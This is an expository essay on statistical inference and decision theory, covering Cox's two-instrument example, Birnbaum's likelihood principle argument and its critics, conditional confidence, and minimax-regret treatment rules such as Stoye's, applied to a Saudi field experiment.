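Moving from error rates to losses makes the reply weaker. Neyman counts every error equally, whether it concerns a box of screws or a vaccine, while Wald's risk is an expected loss, so more harmful errors count for more. Over a thousand lots with at most 2 units at stake in each, the total loss will be close to its expected value. But if one more decision has 5,000 units at stake, the total depends mainly on how that decision turns out. The person making it can then take little comfort from the long run, and judging her by an average requires some other argument.

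Another difficulty arises even in the factory, where every assumption holds. A buyer who rejects after any defect will reject 19 per cent of good lots. If a tenth of the lots are bad, about 73 per cent of the lots she rejects will be good. Both figures are long-run frequencies from the same series. The first is the kind that Neyman's theorem covers, and the buyer can calculate it before any lot arrives, without knowing what share of the lots are bad. The second concerns only the lots she rejects, and it is the one that interests her once she has rejected a lot.

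Fisher's theory gave priority to the second kind of frequency, though without using a prior. Rubin explains that Fisher allowed a probability statement about a population only if the investigator could not recognise a subset of it with a different frequency. The observed sample was to be compared with samples that resembled it "in all relevant respects", and someone still has to decide which respects are relevant.

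## A measurement from one of two instruments

In *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference* (1958), the British statistician David Cox described a case in which one of Fisher's relevant respects is easy to identify. Someone measures an unknown quantity θ once. A coin toss or other random device gives her either a precise or an imprecise instrument, and she knows which she has. A conventional error rate averages over every reading she could have obtained, including readings from the instrument she did not use.

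Similar situations occur in practice. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) gives an example from particle physics, where a particle's type of decay is random under quantum mechanics and determines which detector makes the measurement.

### What a shorter average interval costs

Suppose the coin is fair and both instruments have normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 1 for the precise instrument and 10 for the imprecise one. The scientist reports her reading plus or minus a margin, and wants the interval to contain θ 95 per cent of the time. The obvious margins are 1.96 and 19.6, which give 95 per cent coverage with each instrument. The average margin is 10.78.

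If the 95 per cent has to hold only on average over the coin toss, she can use a smaller average margin. Widening the precise margin by 0.1 raises its coverage by about 1.1 percentage points, while narrowing the imprecise margin by 0.1 lowers its coverage by only about 0.1 points. Together, these changes raise the average coverage and leave the average margin the same, so she can narrow the imprecise margin further and still have 95 per cent coverage on average.

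She should go on trading until a little extra width adds the same coverage with either instrument. A margin h on an instrument with standard deviation σ has coverage 2Φ(h/σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Coverage therefore grows with h at the rate 2φ(h/σ)/σ, where φ is the normal density. Let z₁ and z₂ be the precise and imprecise margins, each measured in standard deviations of its own instrument. The two rates are equal when φ(z₁) = φ(z₂)/10. Since φ(z) is proportional to exp(−z²/2), taking logarithms gives

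z₁² = z₂² + 2 ln 10 ≈ z₂² + 4.61

For the average coverage to be 95 per cent, the two probabilities of missing θ must also add up to 10 per cent. The solution is z₁ = 2.72 and z₂ = 1.68.

| Requirement | Precise margin | Coverage | Imprecise margin | Coverage | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% with each instrument | 1.96 | 95% | 19.6 | 95% | 10.78 |
| 95% on average | 2.72 | 99.4% | 16.8 | 90.6% | 9.75 |

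The intervals are now about 10 per cent shorter on average, but with the imprecise instrument they miss θ 9.4 per cent of the time, almost twice the 5 per cent that the scientist reports. With the precise instrument they hardly ever miss θ, and they are 39 per cent wider than 95 per cent coverage requires.

Cox made the point with a test of whether θ is zero against the possibility that it is about 10. A 5 per cent test on each instrument rejects zero when the reading exceeds 16.4 on the imprecise instrument or 1.64 on the precise one. The most powerful test with a 5 per cent error rate averaged over the two instruments uses cut-offs of roughly 12.8 and 5. It raises the chance of detecting a θ of 10 from about 63 to 69 per cent by allowing nearly all the false rejections to come from the imprecise instrument. A reading of 14 on that instrument then counts as significant at the 5 per cent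 level, although noise alone would produce a reading at least that high 8 per cent of the time.

Cox accepted that this test is appropriate for someone who wants a rule with specified long-run properties, though he doubted that these were sensible properties to want. But he called it "surely no good" for someone who wants to know what can be learned from the data in hand.

### From conditionality to likelihood

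The result of the coin toss is an *ancillary statistic*, a feature of the data whose probability distribution is the same in every state. It carries no information about θ by itself, but it determines how informative the reading is. The group sizes in a randomised trial can also be ancillary and affect how informative the trial's results are.

Under the form of the *conditionality principle* that matters here, if a chance mechanism unrelated to θ picks the experiment, the result is the same evidence about θ as if no other experiment had been considered. Berger and Wolpert (1988), in *The Likelihood Principle*, give the example of a substance that could be tested at either of two equally good laboratories, one in New York and one in California. A coin toss sends it to California. Few people would want the analysis to account for what the New York laboratory might have found.

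The *likelihood principle* is much stronger. The likelihood function is the probability of the observed data as a function of θ. According to the principle, two results with proportional likelihood functions provide the same evidence about θ, even if they come from different experiments.

Suppose two researchers each observe nine successes and three failures, and θ is the chance of success. One had planned to stop after 12 trials, and the other after the third failure. There are 220 ways to arrange nine successes and three failures, but only 55 that end in a failure, so the likelihood functions are 220θ⁹(1 − θ)³ and 55θ⁹(1 − θ)³. Because these are proportional, the two results are the same evidence under the likelihood principle. They differ, however, in their *p-values*. The p-value is the probability, if the hypothesis under test is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed.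 In a test of θ = ½ against larger values, it is 0.073 for the researcher who planned 12 trials and 0.033 for the one who waited for three failures, so only the second result is significant at the 5 per cent level.

In 1962 the American statistician Allan Birnbaum argued that anyone who accepts conditionality and the *sufficiency principle* must also accept the likelihood principle. Most statisticians took the sufficiency principle for granted. Under this principle, two results of one experiment are the same evidence if they give a sufficient statistic the same value. A statistic is *sufficient* if, given its value, the rest of the data has the same distribution in every state. For example, the number of successes in 12 trials is sufficient because the order of successes and failures adds no information about θ.

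Birnbaum's proof, applied to the two researchers, imagines that a fair coin had chosen between their plans.

1. By conditionality, nine successes and three failures under the 12-trial plan are the same evidence whether a coin chose that plan or it was the only one. The same holds for the three-failure plan.
2. Within the coin-toss experiment, suppose someone learns that one of these two results occurred, but not which. The probability that it came from the 12-trial plan is 220/275, or 0.8, whatever θ is. A statistic that merges the two results and records everything else in full is therefore sufficient, so by the sufficiency principle they are the same evidence.
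3. It follows that the two results are also the same evidence when there was no coin.

The argument works for any pair of proportional likelihoods. Cox's scientist refused to average over readings from the instrument she did not use, and now it seems that she must also refuse to average over the readings her own instrument might have given. She would then have to stop using p-values, coverage and Wald's risk as measures of evidence.

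### The dispute over the proof

Durbin (1970), in *On Birnbaum's Theorem on the Relation Between Sufficiency, Conditionality and Likelihood*, observed that the proof fails if a premise is restricted so that people may condition only on features that the most condensed sufficient statistic retains. The merged statistic in step 2 does not record which plan produced the result, so nobody could then condition on the plan. Cox's scientist could still condition on her instrument, because no reading from one instrument has a likelihood proportional to that of a reading from the other. Berger and Wolpert find the restriction bizarre because the right to ignore the New York laboratory would depend on whether some result there, in an experiment that nobody ran, would have had a likelihood proportional to that of the California result.

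In *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* (2014), the philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that Birnbaum's proof relies on two incompatible calculations. In the coin-toss experiment, averaging over both plans gives a p-value of 0.053 for either result, so the results agree. But under conditionality, the researcher must discard that average and report 0.073 or 0.033, depending on the plan she followed. She cannot both use the average and discard it for the same result, and if she conditions, the two results still differ. Mayo concludes that a statistician can accept both of Birnbaum's premises and still reject the likelihood principle.

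Dawid (2014), in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, answers that this is not Birnbaum's conditionality principle. Birnbaum said only that two situations provide the same evidence, not which calculation to prefer. Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, identify the difference more exactly. Mayo applies sufficiency to the output of a statistical method, but conditionality to the researcher's final conclusion. If both principles apply to the final conclusion, the proof holds. In her *Rejoinder* (2014), Mayo maintains that she uses Birnbaum's own definition and that Dawid assumes the proof is sound without showing it.

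Peña and Berger's argument is stronger. A researcher who reports 0.073 under one plan and 0.033 under the other violates the sufficiency principle as Birnbaum stated it, because the two results have the same value of a sufficient statistic and she treats them differently. Mayo's example gives her a reason to reject that principle for experiments that mix plans with different error rates, but she would then be rejecting a premise of the proof, which would still be valid.

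Evans (2014), in another *Discussion* of Mayo's paper, objects for a different reason. The proof needs every link formed by chaining the two principles together, and he sees no good reason to accept them all. His lecture notes, *Theory of Statistical Inference* (2026), illustrate the danger with numbers that have a common factor greater than 1, as 3 and 6 do, and 6 and 8, but not 3 and 8. Peña and Berger reply that "the same evidence" is an equality, and equalities can be chained. This answers the objection if each result has a single evidential meaning, which a frequentist might deny.

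Birnbaum himself came to regret what he called "the monster of the likelihood axiom". Mayo recounts that he came to accept it only for a choice between two values of θ specified in advance. He wanted a concept of evidence that limits the probability of a seriously misleading interpretation, and the likelihood principle does not provide one. Suppose a researcher takes observations with a known standard deviation until their mean is 1.96 standard errors away from zero. Even if θ is zero, she is certain to stop eventually, and she has about a 40 per cent chance of stopping within 169 observations. If she stops at the 169th, her result is, under the likelihood principle, the same evidence about θ as the same mean from a study that had fixed its sample size at 169.

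### A voltmeter that stops at 100

The statistician John Pratt supported the likelihood principle with a story in his discussion of Birnbaum's paper, which Berger and Wolpert retell. An engineer measures the voltage of 25 electron tubes with a very accurate meter. All the readings lie between 72 and 99, and a statistician calculates an ordinary confidence interval for the mean. The statistician then notices that the meter reads only up to 100. He is satisfied when the engineer reassures him that another meter would have been used if any tube had reached 100.

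The next day the engineer mentions that the other meter was broken. The statistician asks whether he would have repaired it before finishing the measurements, and he says no. The statistician then tells him that the data need a different analysis. The engineer is outraged, because every reading is exactly what it would have been if the other meter had worked.

The statistician makes this demand because his 95 per cent guarantee has to hold for every possible mean. With the other meter broken, the usual interval no longer meets that guarantee, because if the mean were 120, most of the readings would have stuck at 100 and the interval would have been far too low. But the broken meter does not change the probability of any sample in which all the readings are below 100. The likelihood function is therefore the same as before, and under the likelihood principle the original analysis stands.

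Conditioning on an ancillary statistic would not help the statistician here, because whether a tube reaches 100 depends on the mean, unlike the result of a coin toss. The engineer's position is still persuasive, at least about what his 25 readings show. Before taking them, though, he would have had good reason to repair the meter.

### How frequentists condition

The simplest frequentist reply to Cox's example is to condition only on the instrument. The scientist uses a margin of 1.96 or 19.6, depending on the instrument, and her 95 per cent is still a frequency, though only among readings from the instrument she used. Mayo defends this by arguing that, in science, a sampling distribution should help avoid misleading inferences in the case at hand, as well as keep errors rare over many uses.

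Jack Kiefer, who worked in Wald's tradition, developed a more general method. His *Admissibility of Conditional Confidence Procedures* keeps a frequentist interpretation but lets the stated confidence vary with how clear-cut the data are. A statistician using this method divides the possible samples into groups before seeing the data. Afterwards, she reports how often her procedure is right within the group that contains her sample. Because she fixes the groups in advance, she cannot condition only when it makes her result look better.

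Berger and Wolpert give an example with two readings, each equally likely to be θ − 1 or θ + 1. If the readings differ, θ must lie halfway between them. If they agree, the scientist can only guess whether to add or subtract 1. Suppose she always subtracts 1. Her procedure is then right 75 per cent of the time. Under Kiefer's method, she would group the samples by whether the readings agree, and report 100 per cent when they differ and 50 per cent when they agree.

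The method can also help where no ancillary statistic suggests the groups. Suppose θ is either −1 or 1, the reading has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the scientist chooses the value with the same sign as the reading. She errs 2.3 per cent of the time. That figure is the same whether the reading is 0.1, which is weak evidence for θ = 1, or 1, which is strong evidence for it. If she groups each reading x with −x, the conditional error rate is 1/(1 + e^(8|x|)). This is 31 per cent for a reading of 0.1 and about 1 in 3,000 for a reading of 1, and the average over all readings is still 2.3 per cent. A Bayesian who began with equal probabilities for the two values would report the same conditional error rates.

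Kiefer left the choice of groups to the user, but sometimes no choice is suitable. Berger and Wolpert describe an experiment with three possible results, whose probabilities are 0.005, 0.005 and 0.99 in the first state and 0.0051, 0.9849 and 0.01 in the second. A test that chooses the second state after either of the first two results errs 1 per cent of the time in both states. Yet the first result is very weak evidence, because it is almost equally probable in both states, and no way of grouping the three results gives an error rate that reflects this.

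### When there are two ancillary statistics

Conditioning on an ancillary statistic also leaves the problem of choosing which one to use when there are several. Peña and Berger discuss an example by Evans, which is easier to follow if each result consists of a letter and a colour.

| State | A, red | A, blue | B, red | B, blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 | 2/12 | 2/12 | 4/12 | 4/12 |
| θ = 2 | 1/12 | 3/12 | 5/12 | 3/12 |

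The letter and the colour are each ancillary, because A has probability 1/3 and red has probability 1/2 in both states. The pair is not ancillary, since it carries all the information about θ. Suppose the statistician picks the state that makes her result more probable. She observes a red A and picks θ = 1. How reliable is her method?

Among results with the letter A, it is right half the time when θ = 1 and three quarters of the time when θ = 2. Among red results, it is right one third of the time when θ = 1 and five sixths of the time when θ = 2. Both pairs of figures are correct conditional frequencies, and nothing in the table favours either pair. The likelihood ratio is 2 to 1 in favour of θ = 1 whether she conditions on the letter or the colour.

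If a chance device had produced the letter first and so selected the experiment, most people would condition on the letter. Evans thinks this physical criterion is sound, but it does not cover problems where conditioning seems essential and the ancillary statistic corresponds to no physical step. He considers conditioning only on what all the largest ancillary statistics have in common. In this example the letter and the colour have nothing in common, so that would mean not conditioning at all. Cox suggested a mathematical criterion in 1971, while *A Unified Scientific Basis for Inference* (2012) favours choosing according to context. Peña and Berger know of no rule that settles every case.

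### What to report and what to do

These arguments are mainly about evidence. Bjørnstad (2014), in another *Discussion* of Mayo's paper, stresses that the likelihood principle is not about evaluating methods, and that it is still worth knowing how methods perform in repeated use. Birnbaum later made a similar distinction. According to a summary of his 1977 paper in *Allan Birnbaum Foundations of Probability and Statistics* (2016), he distinguished literal decisions, as in acceptance sampling, from "decisions" such as rejecting a hypothesis in research, which are meant to express the strength of the evidence.

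Wald's way of scoring rules can still support the likelihood principle when a real coin toss chooses between the 12-trial and three-failure plans. Suppose a researcher in that situation wants an estimate of θ with a small squared error. A common approach uses unbiased estimates, which are right on average. After nine successes and three failures, the unbiased estimate is 9/12 = 0.75 under the 12-trial plan. Under the three-failure plan it is 9/11, or about 0.82, because it leaves out the final failure that the plan guaranteed. Berger and Wolpert show that the researcher can improve on any such pair by replacing both estimates with their weighted average. Here the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the probabilities from step 2 of Birnbaum's proof, and the average is about 0.76. Using it for both results lowers the expected squared error for every θ strictly between 0 and 1, so the original rule is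 inadmissible. If nobody tossed a coin, there is no mixed experiment and this argument does not apply.

A decision-maker in Cox's example needs a loss function for width and errors. Suppose the loss is 1 for each unit of margin, plus 51 if the interval misses θ, whichever instrument she has. With the imprecise instrument, a margin of 16.8 gives an expected loss of 21.6, compared with 22.2 for a margin of 19.6. With the precise one, a margin of 2.72 gives an expected loss of 3.1, compared with 4.5 for a margin of 1.96. The margins of 2.72 and 16.8 minimize her expected loss after the toss, and they are also the margins that gave the shortest average interval before it.

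Unlike the planner whose average risk split into separate terms, she does not need a prior to reach this agreement. For a given instrument and margin, her expected loss is the same for every θ, so no worst state links the two choices, and she has no reason to commit herself before the toss. The conflict in Cox's example is then over the coverage reported with the interval. A laboratory with these costs can use the margin of 16.8 and tell the client that its coverage is 90.6 per cent.

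## Choosing a treatment after a trial with unequal groups

If a coin toss assigns each patient in a trial to one of two treatments, the sizes of the two groups are an ancillary statistic, like the choice of instrument in Cox's example. Stoye's *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples* (2009) derives the exact minimax-regret rule for such a trial. For some trial results, the rule picks a treatment that worked for 55 per cent of its patients over one that worked for 99 per cent.

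### Regret after a trial

Suppose a health service must choose between treatments A and B for a large population of similar patients, each of whom either recovers or does not. The state is the pair of recovery rates, μ_A and μ_B, and the loss from a treatment is the share of patients who do not recover on it. The service's only information about the two rates comes from a trial.

The regret from choosing the worse treatment is the difference between the rates, and the better treatment has no regret. The expected regret of a rule in a given state is therefore

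probability of choosing the worse treatment × |μ_B − μ_A|

If 60 per cent of patients recover on A and 70 per cent on B, a rule that picks A in 5 per cent of possible trials has an expected regret of 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or five lost recoveries per 1,000 patients. If only 61 per cent recover on B, the rule could pick A in 40 per cent of possible trials and still have a lower expected regret, 0.004. Manski sees weighting errors by the size of the loss they cause as a fundamental difference from Neyman and Pearson's theory.

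Plain minimax cannot help choose between rules here. If nobody recovers on either treatment, the loss is 1, the highest possible, whatever the service does. Every rule therefore has the same maximum risk, even one that picks the treatment with fewer recoveries in the trial. If doctors already know the recovery rate on A and the trial tests only B, the minimax rule is to keep A whatever the trial shows. Manski explains in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice* that keeping A guarantees the known rate, while any reasonable rule that sometimes adopts B does worse than that in some state where B is inferior. Savage called minimax "ultra-pessimistic" for this kind of result. In *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, Manski (2004) instead used minimax regret to choose treatments from data from a randomised experiment.

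### Following the sign of the estimate

The *empirical success rule* chooses the treatment with the higher recovery rate in the trial. To find its maximum regret, let τ = μ_B − μ_A be the true effect of choosing B over A. Suppose the trial gives a normally distributed estimate of τ with standard error s, as Armstrong and colleagues assume for a difference between two group means. The rule chooses B if the estimate is positive.

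If τ is positive, the rule wrongly picks A with probability Φ(−τ/s), so its expected regret is τΦ(−τ/s). Writing t for τ/s turns this into

s × tΦ(−t)

Expected regret is low for a tiny effect, because the frequent mistakes do little harm, and for a large one, because the harmful mistakes are rare. It is highest in between, where its derivative is zero and Φ(−t) = tφ(t). This happens at t ≈ 0.75, where the rule errs about 23 per cent of the time and expected regret is about 0.17s. The calculation for negative effects is the same.

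No other rule has a lower maximum regret. Suppose the effect is equally likely to be 0.75s or −0.75s. A Bayesian with this prior would minimise her average regret by picking the treatment that the sign of the estimate favours, and that average would be 0.17s. Every rule therefore has a maximum regret of at least 0.17s.

Manski's 2004 paper gives a looser bound that does not need the normal approximation. For any outcomes between 0 and 1, the maximum expected regret of the empirical success rule is at most about 0.30 × √(1/n_A + 1/n_B), where n_A and n_B are the group sizes. With 500 patients in each group, this bound is 0.019, compared with 0.0054 from the normal calculation.

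Medical researchers often use a more cautious rule. Manski (2026) reports in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that they commonly treat one treatment as the status quo and recommend keeping it unless a test rejects the hypothesis that the two are equally good. A one-sided test at the 5 per cent level adopts B only if the estimate exceeds 1.645s. Its expected regret is highest when the true effect is about 1.46s. At that effect size, the test misses the better treatment 57 per cent of the time, and the expected regret is 0.84s, about five times the maximum for the empirical success rule.

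The difference can be large in a small trial. Suppose doctors know that half of patients recover on A, and they give B to ten patients. Under the 5 per cent test, they adopt B only if nine or ten recover. If the true recovery rate on B is 75 per cent, they keep A about 76 per cent of the time, and the expected regret is 0.19. Under the empirical success rule, they adopt B if six or more recover and toss a coin if five do. They then keep A about 5 per cent of the time, and the expected regret is 0.01. Manski and Tetenov compared the two kinds of rule over a wide range of sample sizes and designs, and the empirical success rule always came much closer to the best possible result. A planner might still prefer the test if she gave more weight to harm from a bad new treatment than to an equal benefit lost by rejecting a good one. Ordinary regret weights the two equally.

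Following the sign of the average outcome can also make the decision for a whole population depend on one result. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) gives the example of a treatment with 100 successes, each worth +1, and 99 failures, each worth −1, when doing nothing is worth 0. The empirical success rule treats everyone, but it would treat nobody if one success had been a failure. The average outcome is only 0.005, with a standard error of about 0.07, so the treatment could easily be moderately good or moderately bad. The paper proposes averaging a nonlinear function of regret, such as its square, so that large losses count for more.

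### Stoye's rule

Stoye showed that if the two groups are equal in size, the exact minimax-regret rule is the empirical success rule, with a coin toss to break ties. If a separate fair coin assigns each patient, the rule depends on the index

I = n_B(ȳ_B − ½) − n_A(ȳ_A − ½)

where ȳ_A and ȳ_B are the recovery rates in the trial. The service chooses B if the index is positive and A if it is negative, and tosses a coin if it is zero.

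The index is easier to understand as a count of points. A patient who recovers on B or fails to recover on A adds a point for B, and any other result adds a point for A. The index is B's points minus half the number of patients, so the treatment with more points is chosen. Because the coin is fair, each patient adds a point for B with probability ½μ_B + ½(1 − μ_A), which equals ½ + τ/2. The distribution of B's points therefore depends on the state only through τ, the difference between the recovery rates.

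Stoye applied the rule to a trial with 1,000 patients on A and 100 on B.

| Treatment | Recovered | Did not recover | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 550 | 450 | 550 | 450 |
| B | 99 | 1 | 1 | 99 |
| Total | 649 | 451 | 551 | 549 |

The index is 549 − 550 = −1, so the rule picks A, even though the recovery rate was 55 per cent on A and 99 per cent on B. The estimated effect is 0.44, with a standard error of about 0.019.

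A fair coin would practically never split 1,100 patients this unevenly. The split is about 27 standard deviations from even, and anyone who saw it would suspect that something had gone wrong with the assignment. But the rule can also go against strong evidence after an ordinary split. Suppose the coin puts 520 patients on A and 480 on B. More than one trial in five would have a split at least this uneven. If 478 patients recover on A and 457 on B, the recovery rates are 91.9 and 95.2 per cent, and a one-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.02 in favour of B. B has 457 + 42 = 499 points out of 1,000, so the index is again −1 and the rule picks A.

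Dividing the index by half the number of patients gives an estimate of τ that is right on average, but it contains noise because coin tosses determine the group sizes. When most patients recover on both treatments, each extra patient on A is likely to add a point for A, even if B is better. Comparing the two recovery rates removes most of this noise. In Stoye's example, the estimate from the index is −0.002, and the difference between the recovery rates is 0.44.

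### The prior that supports the choice

A minimax-regret rule in effect acts on an updated least favourable prior, and Lim and Park use the example to test whether this is reasonable. For Stoye's rule, they can answer the question for every such prior at once.

The expected regret of the rule depends only on the size of the effect, and with 1,100 patients it is highest when the recovery rates differ by about 0.023. Moving prior probability to that difference from any other would increase the average regret, so a least favourable prior must put all its weight on effects of 0.023 in one direction or the other. Under Bayes' theorem, a state with zero prior probability keeps zero probability whatever the data. The posterior therefore also rules out every other effect size, including the one estimated from this trial, which is almost twenty times as large.

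Under the prior in Stoye's own proof, the case for A is weak. The prior gives equal probability to two states. In one, the recovery rate is about 51 per cent on A and 49 per cent on B, and in the other the rates are reversed. Each point for a treatment multiplies the odds that it is better by only 1.047, so A's two-point lead makes the probability that A is better about 52 per cent. Under the same prior, the chance of 99 or more recoveries among 100 patients on B is less than one in 10²⁶, even if B is the better treatment.

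Lim and Park conclude that the rule lacks credibility unless something outside the planner's control binds her to it. They are right about this choice, but an absurd posterior is not enough reason to reject a rule. The empirical success rule in the normal problem has the same defect. Its least favourable prior allows only effects of 0.75 standard errors, so after an estimate of 20 standard errors the posterior is just as far from the data. Nobody objects, because the rule picks the treatment that the data favour. Lim and Park apply their test where the rule's action already looks wrong, and the test shows that the best available rationale for that action is poor. The judgement that the action looks wrong has to come from outside the test, in this case from comparing the recovery rates.

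### Almost the same guarantee

Even a planner who judges rules entirely before seeing the data has a strong reason to avoid Stoye's rule, although the example seems to set ex ante evaluation against common sense. The table compares Stoye's rule with the empirical success rule for a trial that assigns 1,000 patients by coin flip. Expected regret is measured in lost recoveries per 1,000 later patients.

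| Recovery rates | Stoye's rule: chance of error | Stoye's rule: expected regret | Empirical success: chance of error | Empirical success: expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48.8% and 51.2% | 22% | 5.4 | 22% | 5.4 |
| 92% and 95% | 17% | 5.1 | 3% | 0.8 |
| 2% and 4% | 26% | 5.3 | 3% | 0.6 |

Both rules have their maximum regret in the first row, where outcomes are most variable. The noise from the group sizes almost disappears there, because an extra patient is about equally likely to add a point for either treatment. Stoye's rule has the lower maximum regret, but by well under 1 per cent. In the other two rows, the empirical success rule has less than a sixth of the expected regret of Stoye's rule. In about one trial in twenty in the second state, Stoye's rule would pick A even though a 5 per cent test favoured B.

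These large differences do not affect the maximum regret because they occur away from the worst case. The same thing happens when Stoye extends his result to outcomes anywhere between 0 and 1. His method replaces an outcome of 0.7, for example, with a random draw that gives 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. This discards information but does not raise the maximum regret, because the worst states already have only outcomes of 0 and 1. Manski warns that the resulting rule may be inadmissible.

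Stoye's rule has an advantage in very small trials. With only two patients, the coin puts both on the same treatment half the time, and the empirical success rule then cannot compare the two treatments. Stoye's rule instead compares the patients' recovery rate with one half. His paper reports that minimax-regret rules can differ substantially from the empirical success rule, including in maximum regret, for small samples and certain designs.

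### Fixing the rule once the groups are known

A regulation could oblige the health service to follow Stoye's rule. The service would then give everyone A after seeing success rates of 55 and 99 per cent, and critics could no longer say that the plan was not credible. But the service would still need a reason to bind itself to this rule. It could have bound itself to the empirical success rule instead, which has almost the same maximum regret and much lower regret in many other states.

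The service could also wait until it knows the group sizes, then commit to a rule before it sees any outcomes. It would then follow the conditionality principle and still judge a whole rule in advance. With 1,000 patients on A and 100 on B, the maximum expected regret of the empirical success rule is about 0.009. For Stoye's rule it is about 0.41, which occurs when everyone recovers on B and a little under 60 per cent recover on A. His rule is then almost certain to pick A. Before the coin tosses, such a split had almost no influence on the rule's average performance. Once the split has occurred, the planner has no reason to keep averaging over the others. Conditioning also loses very little here, whereas in Cox's example it made the average interval about 10 per cent wider.

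Another remedy is to assign exactly half of the patients to each treatment. If n_A = n_B, the index is the group size times the difference between the recovery rates, and Stoye's rule becomes the empirical success rule. Equal groups also help when there are more than two treatments. *Minimax-regret treatment rules with many treatments* finds that the empirical success rule performs poorly in unbalanced designs, and that balanced designs are better when the planner has the same prior information about every treatment. One reason is that recovery rates vary more in small groups, so a treatment given to few patients is more likely to have the highest rate by chance.

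However, balancing the whole trial does not balance every subgroup. An experimenter can plan equal numbers of men and women on each treatment, but cannot plan equal numbers for every combination of characteristics that someone may later want to examine.

### Subgroups in a Saudi experiment

Lim and Park look for such disagreements in an experiment that the economists Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott published in 2020. Most of the Saudi men in it privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. The experimenters corrected this belief for a randomly chosen half of 500 participants. At the end, each man could sign his wife up for a job-matching service or take a cash bonus. Of the men who received the information, 32.0 per cent signed their wives up, compared with 23.5 per cent of the others, a difference of about 2.1 standard errors.

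Lim and Park imagine a policymaker who decides separately for each type of man whether to provide the information. They define the types by one, two or three of twelve pre-treatment characteristics, such as education, employment and beliefs about other men, and keep the 18,291 combinations with at least five men in each group. Under Stoye's rule, the policymaker would withhold the information from 18 distinct subgroups for which a one-sided test supports providing it. Two of these tests are significant at the 5 per cent level and the other 16 only at the 10 per cent level.

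One subgroup is men whose wives were not employed, who knew few other participants and who gave low estimates of other men's support. Seven of the 30 informed men signed their wives up, compared with one of the 16 uninformed men. The points in favour of providing the information are 7 + 15 = 22 out of 46, so the index is again −1. Because most men in both groups declined the service, the 14 extra informed men mostly added points against the information.

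Lim and Park report a p-value of 0.041 for this subgroup, using a normal approximation that is poor with only one sign-up among 16 men. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible ways of dividing the eight sign-ups between the groups, gives about 0.15. The evidence against Stoye's rule is therefore much weaker here than in the example with 1,100 patients. The least favourable effect for 46 men, about 0.11, is also well within the uncertainty around the estimate of 0.17. Stoye's prior still fits the data badly, because it puts the sign-up rates at about 44 and 56 per cent.

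The 18 subgroups all come from the same 500 men and many overlap, so they are not 18 separate pieces of evidence. Two of them, for example, use slightly different education cut-offs and contain almost the same men. Lim and Park acknowledge the overlap but argue that random assignment makes each subgroup a valid experiment in its own right. That justifies applying the rule to each subgroup, but it does not show how often a policymaker would face the problem. A search through more than 18,000 combinations will also produce some significant results by chance.

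A policymaker deciding about these 46 men would probably also consider the other 454. Stoye's rule leaves them out because his result allows the recovery rates of different kinds of people to be completely unrelated. The test and the empirical success rule, as Lim and Park apply them, also treat each subgroup separately. In the whole sample, where the groups were about equal, Stoye's rule would provide the information.

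Stoye himself found this separation troubling. In a passage quoted in Manski's lectures, he writes that medical researchers would hardly ignore results from white patients when treating black patients unless their samples were extremely large, and that they would surely not want to split the data by "an arbitrary covariate that happens to be in the data set". As the number of possible types grows, most types have no patients in the trial, and the minimax-regret rule approaches one that ignores the data. To remedy this, Stoye proposed in 2012 to limit how much average outcomes can differ between types. The minimax-regret rule then pools everyone's data if the limit is tight enough and uses each type's data separately if it is loose enough. These thresholds shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

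### When the test is the cautious one

The opposite disagreement is far more common in the Saudi data. In 10,304 of the 18,291 combinations, or 56 per cent, the test at the 5 per cent level leads to withholding the information and Stoye's rule to providing it. The reverse happens in only three. Even at the 10 per cent level, the figures are 8,434 and 21.

Lim and Park follow Manski in blaming the test when it is more cautious than Stoye's rule, because minimax regret is already a worst-case criterion and the test requires even more evidence. When Stoye's rule is more cautious, they blame the rule. This is reasonable if the aim is to pick the better treatment and both kinds of error matter equally, since the estimated effect of the information is positive in most of these cases. But Stoye's rule is not quite "cautious", because it does not favour either treatment. In 552 combinations it provides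 the information even though informed men signed up less often than the others.

Lim and Park instead propose *minimising maximum regret over a confidence set*. Manski had suggested treating a set of estimates as if it contained the true state, and left the use of confidence sets for later research. After seeing the data, the planner calculates a confidence interval for the effect and considers only the states inside it. In Stoye's example, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.48. Adopting B has no regret anywhere in it, while keeping A has a regret of up to 0.48, so she adopts B.

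Now suppose the interval includes zero and extends a distance w on either side of a positive estimate τ̂. The largest regret from adopting B is w − τ̂, and the largest from keeping A is w + τ̂. The planner adopts B because its largest regret is smaller. If τ̂ is negative, she keeps A. She therefore follows the sign of the estimate, whatever confidence level she uses. This is the empirical success rule, so the maximum expected regret is still 0.17s. She also adopts B whenever she would have done so under the significance test, which rules out the kind of disagreement that Lim and Park found in the 18 subgroups.

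This result depends on the planner having to choose one treatment for everybody. If she can divide the population and the interval includes zero, she can lower her worst regret within the interval by giving B to a share (w + τ̂)/2w of people. In the subgroup of 46 men, a 95 per cent interval leads her to inform about 94 per cent of similar men, and a 99 per cent interval about 84 per cent. The share therefore depends on the confidence level, which the decision problem does not determine. Dividing the population this way also weakens the guarantee she had before the trial, since the rule's maximum expected regret with 95 per cent intervals is about 0.27s.

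## Betting on an urn with unknown contents

The health service weakened its original guarantee by waiting for its trial results and then dividing its patients between the treatments. A bet on a single ball can weaken a guarantee in the same way. In 1961 the American economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that, in one common version, holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion the bettor doesn't know.

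### Known and unknown odds

Someone draws one ball, and the bettor wins a prize if it has the colour she chose, red or black. In one version of the bet, yellow wins nothing. In the other, yellow wins the prize whichever colour she chose.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Red, yellow wins nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black, yellow wins nothing | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red, yellow also wins | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
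| Black, yellow also wins | 2/3 | 2/3 |

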